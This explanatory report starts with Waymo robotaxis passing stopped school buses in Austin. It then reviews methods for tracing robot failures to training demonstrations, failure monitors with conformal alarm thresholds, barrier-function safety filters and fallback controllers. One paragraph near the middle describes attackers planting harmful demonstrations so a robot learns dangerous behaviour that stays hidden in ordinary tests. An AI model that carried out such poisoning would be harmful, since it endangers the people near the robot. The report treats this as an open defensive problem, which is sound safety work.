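By 1 December, the Austin school district had issued Waymo 20 citations since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had repaired, so at least eight have no published explanation. Waymo also refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road at the times when children board and leave buses.

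In early December, the district helped Waymo look for the problem by providing seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The NTSB also noted an incident on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports one on 25 March.

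On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether their repair was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The query will also examine what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

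The regulator's statement shows that the violations continued, but it does not show that the repair had no effect, and a query is not a finding that the repair failed. The fault was widespread for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and much more time has passed since. If incidents had fallen from three a week to one a week, for example, there would have been 27 in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, so most would still have come after the repair. The real rates are unknown because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

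Waymo's reply also has limits, because a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation. All 519 school buses in Austin have cameras, so several months without a citation there would be good evidence of improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays. The evidence is weaker elsewhere; Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation.

It is also difficult to compare Waymo fairly with human drivers. The Austin school district's police department has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing school buses, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. The department's assistant chief, Travis Pickford, objected that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. But that compares individual drivers with a whole fleet, which encounters far more buses than any one person does. A more useful figure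 would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, spoke of thousands of safe school-bus encounters a week across the country (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), but gave no rate for Austin. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

Pickford's comparison does reflect a real difference, though. Only one driver learns from a ticket, while cars that run the same software share its faults. The August release changed the predictions and made the same mistake possible in about 3,000 cars at once. A repair can reach all of them just as quickly, but it works only if engineers have found the right cause. The NTSB is still looking for the cause of the 12 January incident. Koopman expected the board's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began in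 January 2026.

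## Tracing a robot's failure to its training data

When Waymo's cars passed school buses, its engineers could search the software for a recent change. A failure is harder to trace in a policy trained on demonstrations, because the cause may be in a few recordings out of several hundred, and the trained network doesn't store which recording led to which action.

The direct test of a suspect demonstration is to retrain the policy without it and see whether the failure disappears. Testing 120 demonstrations one at a time takes 120 training runs, and testing combinations takes far more. An *influence function* estimates the result of each retraining from one trained policy.

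### Three demonstrations and a cup

Suppose a robot carries a tray past a cup of hot coffee, and its policy is a single number θ, the distance in centimetres between its hand and the cup as it passes. Three people demonstrate distances of 10, 11 and 3 cm. Training minimises the average loss ½(θ − a)², where a is the demonstrated distance, so θ becomes the mean, 8 cm. If the tray sticks out 9 cm from the hand towards the cup, the robot knocks the cup over. Without the third demonstration, θ would be 10.5 cm and the tray would miss the cup.

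The influence of a demonstration on some quantity f is

Ψ = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of that demonstration's loss, which shows how strongly and in which direction the demonstration shifts the weights in training. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. ∇f measures how f changes with the weights. Ψ is the rate at which f changes as the demonstration counts for slightly more in training. Removing one of n demonstrations reduces how much it counts by 1/n, so the estimated change in f is −Ψ/n.

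In the example, f is the distance itself, so ∇f and H are both 1. For the third demonstration, ∇ℓ is 8 − 3 = 5 and Ψ is −5. The formula predicts that removing this demonstration raises the distance by 5/3 cm, to 9.7 cm. Retraining without it gives 10.5 cm. The formula identifies the harmful demonstration but underestimates its effect, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. For a simple average like this one, the error is 1% when an engineer removes one of 100 demonstrations, but the real change is twice the estimate when the engineer removes half of them.

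### From single actions to whole runs

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied influence functions to robots that learn by imitation. A failed run may contain hundreds of actions, and nobody has recorded what the right ones would have been. Their method therefore works from the outcome:

1. Train a policy and let the robot attempt the task, 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation. Mark each run R = 1 for success or R = −1 for failure.
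2. For every action in these runs, estimate how much each demonstrated action made it more likely.
3. Multiply these influences by the mark of the run and add them up for each demonstration.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

For runs of T steps, the score of a demonstration d is

score(d) = average over runs of (R/T) · Σ Σ Ψ(action in the run, action in d)

where the sums cover all actions in the run and all actions in d. A demonstration loses points when it encouraged what the robot did in failed runs, and gains points when it encouraged what the robot did in successful ones.

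The mark applies to the whole run, so a good reach for the cup counts against the demonstrations behind it if the robot later drops the cup. When errors compound, many of the penalised actions may result from one early slip. Averaging over runs removes some of this noise. In simulation, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on the most complex task.

### A bookshelf, a bin and a rope

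Agia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm. Every demonstration had succeeded, so looking for failures would not have revealed the harmful ones.

In the first task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. In 60 demonstrations, the book stood alone in front of a white background, and the expert pulled it out horizontally. In another 60, a second book lay on top, and the expert pulled vertically to keep the second book from falling. Only 20 of those had a white background, and the other 40 had a dark one. Three quarters of the white scenes therefore showed a horizontal pull, and the policy learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally. In tests with a white background, it often pulled horizontally despite the second book, which fell. It succeeded in 11 of 25 runs (44%). After the team removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations,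 it succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%).

A competing method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. It apparently attributed the failures to the second book, which was present whenever the robot failed, instead of to the background. Removing data on that basis would discard the demonstrations that show how to handle a second book.

The second task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The expert slid the bin in 80 demonstrations and first lifted it into position in 40. Before testing, the team shifted the weight inside the bin, which the camera could not detect and which made sliding unreliable. The original policy slid the bin every time and always failed. When trained on data chosen by CUPID, the robot lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88% of runs. The sliding demonstrations were sound when recorded and became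 harmful only after the weight was shifted.

The third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, had 160 demonstrations at four levels of quality. Removing old demonstrations in some tests and adding selected new ones in others raised success by an average of 38 percentage points.

How much data to remove depends on the task. In simulation, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough to train a policy to lift an object, but on a task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. CUPID ranks the demonstrations, but an engineer still has to choose how many to remove.

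All these marks recorded whether the robot completed the task. A safety engineer could instead give −1 to any run in which something fell or a hand came too close to a face, and the formula would work the same way. Agia and colleagues did not test this.

### CUPID in other hands

The strongest support for CUPID comes from *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing method. The team started with ten successful real-robot runs for each of three tasks and 1,200 simulated demonstrations. They trained policies on the real runs plus either all the simulated demonstrations or a selected 600, and tested each policy 40 times per task.

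| Simulated data added | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

Training on randomly selected demonstrations did no better than training on all of them, so the gain came from which demonstrations CUPID kept rather than from training on fewer. However, the test used only successful runs, so it is evidence that influence scores find helpful data, but weaker evidence that they can trace a failure.

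CUPID scores each demonstration separately and ignores how they interact, a weakness that Agia and colleagues acknowledge and TUCO addresses. Suppose five demonstrations pass to the left of the cup and three to the right, and the policy takes the more common route. Removing any single left-hand demonstration changes nothing, so each appears harmless, but removing three sends the robot to the right. Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because ten near-copies of one useful demonstration all get high scores and crowd out different ones. TUCO records how each demonstration affects each test run separately, then prefers demonstrations that help overall and affect different runs from those already chosen. In simulated tests, this raised success by an average of only 2.1 percentage points over CUPID's ranking, so interactions mattered less there than the table might suggest.

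*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, using approximations that cut the computing time for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU hours to 26. On six real tasks, the model succeeded in 68% of runs after training on the best two thirds of the data, 60% after training on all of it and 50% after training on a random two thirds. With 150 runs per policy, chance could explain the gap between 68% and 60%, but not the gap between 68% and 50%. In simulation, removing half the data raised average success by just 0.9 percentage points across 50 tasks, and lowered it when the model learned only five or ten tasks.

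### Different seeds, different suspects

The formula for Ψ assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. H would also have more entries than any computer could store. Agia and colleagues therefore compress each slope to 4,000 numbers and approximate H. They also replaced the policy's usual loss with a simpler measure of its output, because the demonstrations that scored as influential under the usual loss rarely resembled what the robot had done. The scores are best used to identify demonstrations that may have caused the failure, and retraining can then test whether they did.

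That list may depend partly on chance. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, tested methods that choose demonstrations of other tasks to supplement a few of the target task. Two methods related to CUPID, QoQ and DataMIL, gave success rates of 29.8% and 30.8% on one simulated benchmark, compared with 30.9% for random selection. A third, RoboDrop, reached 33.4%. When the team repeated the selection with a different random seed, only about 26 to 32 of the 45 demonstrations that methods of this kind chose for a task stayed the same. An investigator who repeated such an analysis after an accident might therefore blame a partly different set of recordings.

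The finding by Jeong and colleagues is a good reason to repeat an analysis with several seeds before deleting anything. It is not a failed replication of the bookshelf and bin results, because they did not test CUPID, and they were promoting a faster method of their own. Agia and colleagues used a single trained policy for their scores and expect that averaging over several would make them more accurate.

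QoQ did much better in its developers' own tests, where some of the data was known to be bad. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, mixed 100 successful simulated demonstrations with 100 failed ones and had QoQ keep the best 100. Of the recorded moments it kept, 99.4% came from successes. For a real arm trained to grasp a banana on 60 successful and 40 failed demonstrations, the figure was 83.6%. The policy trained on this selection succeeded in 86.7% of runs.

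QoQ compares each demonstrated action with the single most relevant moment in a small set of good examples. CUPID averages over everything the robot did, which Lee and colleagues found less reliable on the banana task. In another experiment, they used failed runs as examples of what to avoid. The robot had opened a cabinet in only five of 20 attempts, and it improved after they removed the demonstrations that contributed most to its failures.

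### Where a small slip would grow

Influence scores start from the outcome of a run. Ludwig (2026), in *DRAP*, instead ranks the moments within demonstrations by how much the robot's surroundings and mechanics could amplify a small deviation. Around each moment, a program fits the equation

s(t+1) = A s(t) + B a(t) + c

to a short stretch of the recording, where s is the robot's state, a is the expert's action, and A, B and c are the quantities it estimates. The largest singular value of A is the greatest factor by which one step can stretch a small deviation in the state if the action stays the same. The program divides this factor by the median for the whole dataset and limits the result to between 0.25 and 4. A score of 2 therefore means that a moment is twice as sensitive as a typical one.

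Ludwig uses the scores to keep a robot from forgetting old skills, not to trace failures. When the policy learns new tasks, the training program makes smaller changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for the expert's actions at sensitive moments. Ludwig tested this only in simulation, with the vision-language-action model OpenVLA, which learned three groups of tasks in turn without access to the earlier demonstrations. Afterwards, average success across all three groups was 26% with ordinary training and 55% with DRAP. Success was still 51% when every moment had the same score, so ranking the moments contributed little. Most of the gain came from protecting important parts of the network and from limiting in advance which parts could change.

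Ludwig describes the score as a relative indicator, not a guarantee of stability. One reason is that it leaves out the policy's own response. In the one-millimetre example, where the deviation grows by a fifth per step without correction, A is 1.2 for both the expert and the copy. Both therefore get the same score, even though the deviation shrinks under the expert and keeps growing under the copy.

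The estimate of A can also be wrong. In that example, the expert's correction is always −0.21 times the deviation, so the recordings determine only the combined factor of 0.99. Ludwig's fitting method favours small coefficients and scales states and actions to similar ranges, so it would split the 0.99 evenly between the state and the action. That would put A at about 0.5, which makes an unstable hand look very stable. Real demonstrations vary more, and deliberate disturbances during recording would help separate the effects of state and action.

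### Rare failures and planted data

An influence score can reflect only what happens in the test runs. CUPID can rank data using successful runs alone, but it cannot trace a dangerous action that the robot never performed. If a robot does something dangerous in 1% of its runs, 25 test runs have a 22% chance of including at least one case, and 100 runs have a 63% chance. Even if the action does appear, the score would rest on one or two examples.

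People can also corrupt training data on purpose. Afroze, Tu and Hei (2024), in *Securing the Future*, warn that attackers could insert harmful examples so that a robot learns dangerous behaviour, and list detecting such data as an open question. An attacker would want the data to look normal and the behaviour to stay hidden in ordinary tests, and without a visible failure, there would be nothing to trace with an influence score. The experiments with CUPID, QoQ, ATHENA and TUCO did not include planted data. The bad recordings that QoQ had to find were missed grasps and misplaced cans, which nobody had tried to hide.

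## Monitors and limits for learned controllers

Data audits usually start from failures that have already happened, so a robot near people also needs protection during the run. A monitor detects when a run is going wrong. A limit restricts what the robot can do next, whether or not a monitor has detected a problem.

### What a monitor measures

Most monitors for learned policies calculate a single failure score from the run so far and raise an alarm when the score crosses a set threshold. They differ mainly in how they calculate it.

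*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models. Before choosing an action, such a model converts the images and the instruction into long lists of numbers, which the detector takes as input. In some simulated tests, these lists fell into the same region whenever the robot was failing, even on different tasks. The detector is a small network that learns to recognise failure from runs that people have marked as successes or failures. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

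FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, needs no examples of failure. In its best version, a network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations land farther from the centre of that distribution than familiar ones, so the method uses the squared distance from the centre as its score.

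Another approach is to compare successive plans. Each new chunk of predicted actions overlaps with the previous one, and a large disagreement in the overlap suggests that the policy is failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines this check with a vision-language model, because a robot that has stalled may keep producing consistent plans. The combined monitor, Sentinel, detected over 97% of failures by diffusion policies in simulated and real tests.

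The consistency check is slow, however. When Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 sampled plans per decision, it took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. In their simulations, the check usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. They left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so this result doesn't apply to Sentinel as a whole.

Two detectors predict what should happen next. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a network on successful demonstrations to predict how the camera image should change after a given series of commands. If the gripper closes and rises but the needle stays on the table, each image may look normal, but the change doesn't match the commands. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used similar predictions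 for tasks with many stages, where a small deviation may become irreversible only much later. Their detector also learns from failed runs.

### Setting the alarm level

All these detectors need a threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. Engineers can set it with *conformal prediction*, which uses the scores of past successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms.

Suppose a robot completes nine successful runs, and the highest scores in those runs, in order, are

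2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2

For N runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the alarm level is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With N = 9 and α = 0.1, that is position 9, so the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 4.2. If the next successful run resembles the first nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has a one in ten chance of causing a false alarm. The same argument applies to any kind of score, including a poor one.

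Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which again makes the highest peak the alarm level. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs they might have collected. For any one set, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

With so few runs, a single record determines the alarm level. If the robot had fumbled in the ninth run of the example, recovered and reached a score of 5.5, the alarm level would be 5.5, and the monitor would miss a later failure that peaks at 5. This is an example of branching at a threshold set by stored experience.

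SAFE, FAIL-Detect and Foresight vary the alarm threshold during the task, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be alarming while the arm is at rest. FAIL-Detect averages the scores from some successful runs at each moment, then uses other successful runs to set how far a score can rise above that average before triggering an alarm.

### When new runs differ from old ones

The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. The exact condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the runs would not change their joint probability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings can all violate this condition.

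Xu and colleagues saw this on a real two-armed robot. They calibrated the monitor under normal conditions, then gave the robot a crumpled towel to fold, or a green towel to wipe with after it had trained only with white and grey ones. The robot still succeeded in 52 to 76% of runs, but with some scores the monitor flagged most runs as failures. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new setting helped, though a household robot can't collect such runs for every new towel. Some of the false alarms may have been useful, because many of the successful runs were slow or jerky.

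SAFE has the same problem because it is meant to monitor tasks that were not in its data. On three of five benchmarks, successful runs of new tasks set off false alarms more often than the chosen rate allowed.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare SAFE for such changes by adding new runs of the policy, with extra objects in view or a reworded instruction, to the data for training and calibration. It reports the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For the policy π0 on a real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that declared every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. For a second policy, π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 that such a monitor would have scored.

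Even when the condition holds, conformal prediction limits only false alarms in successful runs and gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor will detect.

### How many failures, and how soon

Detection results vary widely. For FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages slightly overstate the method's performance, since nobody knows in advance which score will be best.

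SAFE reports a different measure, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, which would be 50% by chance. On new tasks this averaged 78% in simulation, but no method tested on the real arm exceeded 64%. One likely reason is that the arm failed in more varied ways on the 13 real tasks, which included unfolding a cloth and closing a door.

On longer tasks, Foresight reached a balanced accuracy of 94%, 80% and 78% on three simulated benchmarks, compared with 88%, 74% and 64% for the better version of SAFE. Zhang and colleagues chose the accepted false-alarm rate that gave each method its best result, so all these figures are optimistic. On real robot arms, Foresight gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 79% to 93% of the time.

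A detector trained on one policy may not suit another. When Foresight learned from runs by a policy called ACT and then monitored π0.5, this probability fell to 56%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and comes back for it later, while ACT rarely recovers. A detector trained only on ACT may mistake the start of a recovery for a failure.

The most impressive results come from the surgical robot. With a camera at the wrist, the monitor detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful runs. On the two tasks with a real robot, it detected 76 of 80 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 successful runs. With a fixed camera, the same method detected only 46.2% of failures, so camera position mattered more than most differences between algorithms.

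These tests used recorded runs, and the team caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper. The monitor detected 98.7% of those, compared with 87.8% of the failures that arose on their own. Each task also had its own calibration runs. Such favourable conditions would be rare in a hospital or household.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail, a monitor with these overall rates produces about one correct alarm and 2.5 false ones per 100 runs. People may then ignore the alarms, or engineers may delay the response to them, as Uber's engineers did.

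The surgical monitor raised its alarm on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds for a lost grip on tissue and 3.4 seconds for a needle that started in an unusual place. In the one-millimetre example, the hand is 61 mm off its path one second before it reaches the cup. A monitor with a one-second delay would have to detect the deviation before then, and the arm would still need time to stop.

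As in the data audits, success usually means only that the robot completed its task, so the calibration data may include a run in which it brushed somebody's face.

### A filter on the next action

A limit needs a definition of danger and a model of how the robot moves, but it does not have to recognise failure. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes the underlying trade-off between learned policies, which let a robot do more but guarantee little about the results, and formal methods, which give guarantees that hold only under a given model.

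A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. It passes on the policy's action if that action is safe and otherwise substitutes the closest safe one. Unlike a divergence penalty, it does not change how the policy is trained.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula h that is zero or positive in every state that engineers consider safe. These states form the *safe set*. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

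dh/dt ≥ −k h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the robot cannot leave the set. Engineers must also show that the robot always has an action that satisfies the inequality.

Take a wheeled robot that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at up to b = 2 m/s². It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, a suitable barrier function is

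h = d − v²/(2b)

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Putting this into the inequality gives an upper limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ b (k h/v − 1)

The table shows the limit at a speed of 1 m/s, with k = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.75 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1.25 m | 1.00 m | 0 |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | −1 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

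If the policy commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at a distance of 2 metres, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 0.75 metres, it replaces the same command with braking at 1 m/s². The limit changes gradually with distance, so a 2 mm error in the distance changes the permitted acceleration by only 0.004 m/s². Under a rule that stops the robot at 499 mm but not at 501 mm, the same error could determine whether the robot stops.

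A filter can also contain an error that grows in the loop. In the one-millimetre example, suppose the hand must stay within 90 mm of its path, with the cup at 100 mm, and the filter lets the remaining margin shrink by at most a tenth per step. At a deviation of 85 mm, the copied controller would apply a correction of 16.15 mm. The filter would raise this to 16.5 mm, which is enough to keep the hand inside the limit.

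Barrier functions have worked on real robots. The Robotarium at the Georgia Institute of Technology lets people run their own programs on a group of small wheeled robots over the internet, and barrier functions adjust the commands when robots would otherwise collide. The barrier functions work regardless of how a user's program chooses its commands, so they could be applied to a learned policy in the same way. But cameras track the robots from above and the floor is flat, which makes preventing collisions much easier than in a kitchen.

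### Handing over to a simpler controller

A second kind of limit, called the Simplex architecture, switches from the learned policy to a simple fallback controller. Engineers first prove that the fallback controller brings the robot to safety from a known set of states. The learned policy may act only while the robot stays within that set.

For the robot approaching the wall, the fallback could be to brake at 2 m/s², which stops it within 0.25 metres from a speed of 1 m/s. Suppose a program checks ten times a second whether braking would still work after the policy's next action. At 0.40 metres from the wall, continuing at the same speed would leave 0.30 metres, so the policy keeps control. At 0.30 metres, continuing would leave 0.20 metres, less than the robot needs to stop, so the fallback takes over and the robot stops 0.05 metres from the wall.

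Control has to pass to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. A failure monitor with a 0.98-second delay would let the robot travel almost a metre before braking.

F-16 fighters have carried a system of this type since 2014. It continually predicts whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. When the margin is nearly gone, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 from a dive over Arizona after the student pilot lost consciousness. The system protects against a human pilot's errors rather than a learned policy's, but the switching principle is the same.

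### What the guarantees leave out

Both methods rely on the same three assumptions, and a robot can violate each of them without any fault in the mathematics.

The first concerns sensing. If a robot approaching a wall at 1 m/s receives its distance readings 0.2 seconds late, the wall appears 0.45 metres away when it is 0.25 metres away. The filter then lets the robot brake less hard than it needs to. An obstacle that the sensors miss doesn't appear in h.

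The model of the motion can also be wrong. On a wet floor, the wheeled robot might brake at only 1 m/s². The filter would still classify the robot as just safe when it is 0.25 metres from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, but it would hit the wall at 0.7 m/s. The hand in the one-millimetre example is even more sensitive to such errors. If an uncorrected deviation grows by a quarter per step instead of a fifth, the same filter lets the hand go from 85 mm to the cup in four steps, or 0.08 seconds.

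The third assumption is that the formula covers the danger. The barrier function for the wall treats the obstacle as fixed. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, braking alone may not satisfy the inequality, and the robot would have to back away or move aside. The formula also leaves out what the robot is carrying, so an emergency stop could throw hot coffee over someone.

For the same reason, stopping is not always safe. A two-legged robot that switches off its motors falls over. A robot hand that freezes while pressing somebody against a table keeps pressing, and one that lets go may drop a heavy pan. Other fallbacks can be worse than standing still, as when Cruise's car pulled over with a woman underneath. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback to suit the situation, which again depends on recognising the situation correctly.

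### Training the limit into the network

Engineers can instead try to make the policy itself stay within a limit. In *adversarial training*, a program searches for the small change to an input that would most increase the network's error, then trains the network to respond correctly despite that change.

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested this idea and a more general version on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network turned laser scanner readings into driving commands. Under the safety rule, the network must never choose to drive forward when the scanner detected something within 20 cm in front. The team trained the network with three increasingly strict versions of the rule and used a method that could prove compliance.

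The network with ordinary training completed all seven test scenarios, which included a narrow hallway and a route around a table, while the three safety-trained networks completed five, four and none. But the team found a pattern of scanner readings that made the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The safety-trained networks were immune to such patterns.

In the networks with the two milder rules, the errors shifted and occurred only while driving forward, close to the situations that the rule covered. In a separate test with a camera, a network had to recognise hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. It misread two gestures after ordinary training and 18 after training to resist changes too small for a person to see. Those 18 errors were spread over all seven scenarios.

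A filter would have suited the laser rule better. The rule depends only on the scanner readings, so a few lines of code outside the network could block the forward command whenever something was within 20 cm. The ordinary network would keep its skill at all other times. This works only because engineers can write the rule down, which they can't do for a condition like "the cup is about to slip".

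Later tests of adversarial training gave less discouraging results. They come from a 2026 study of a different problem, in which the robot does not carry out the policy's commands exactly.

### Worn joints and heavy loads

*Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboStress, a simulated stress test that adds friction, play in the gears, flexing joints and errors in compensating for gravity. It combines these into seven conditions, such as a heavy load or worn bearings. The resulting errors depend on the arm's posture and recent movements, unlike simple random noise.

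The table shows how often the vision-language-action model π0.5 completed its tasks. *Self-compensation* is the team's own remedy.

| Condition | Original policy | Adversarial training | Self-compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 97.0% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Heavy load | 44.1% | 38.9% | 56.8% |
| Friction that changes with temperature | 54.1% | 55.9% | 60.5% |
| Gear play that changes with temperature | 83.4% | 83.1% | 84.8% |
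| Worn gears | 33.2% | 40.2% | 41.8% |
| Worn gears and bearings in all joints | 29.5% | 33.8% | 38.6% |
| Average of all seven conditions | 49.1% | 49.8% | 56.6% |

The policy and its training data were the same in every condition, so the drop from 97.0% to 49.1% came entirely from changes to the simulated body. A second model, π0, fell from 91.1% to 41.7%. The team chose how severe the simulated wear was, though they adjusted the heavy-load model to match a real arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights.

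Adversarial training helped with worn gears, did harm with a heavy load and made little difference to π0.5 on average. It lowered π0's average success rate to 38.8%. But on two real arms, it raised average success by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the arm and the model. It therefore no longer looks as harmful as Lechner and colleagues found it to be, although they used a very different robot, networks and safety rules.

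After each movement, self-compensation uses the robot's own joint sensors to compare what the policy commanded with what the arm did, then trains a small added part of the network to allow for the difference. If the arm tends to stop short, the policy learns to command a slightly larger movement. On the real arms, average success rose from 38–43% to 71–76%, with 100 runs for each combination of arm, model and method. One arm was new and the other had been in use for a year, but their execution errors were almost the same size, so even a new robot needs this kind of correction.

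A more direct remedy, subtracting the average error of the last chunk of actions from the next chunk, reduced π0's success rate in simulation from 41.7% to 23.6%. A likely reason is that the error depends on the arm's posture and load, so a correction that suits one movement can make the next one less accurate.

Self-compensation carries a similar risk. The policy keeps learning from its own movements during operation, so a faulty joint sensor could make it learn a wrong correction that persists. The training program penalizes large changes to the original weights, which should slow such a drift. Lee and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than accidents, and they warn that the gains do not guarantee safety. An adapted policy may also differ from the one used to calibrate a monitor, so engineers would have to check the alarm level again.
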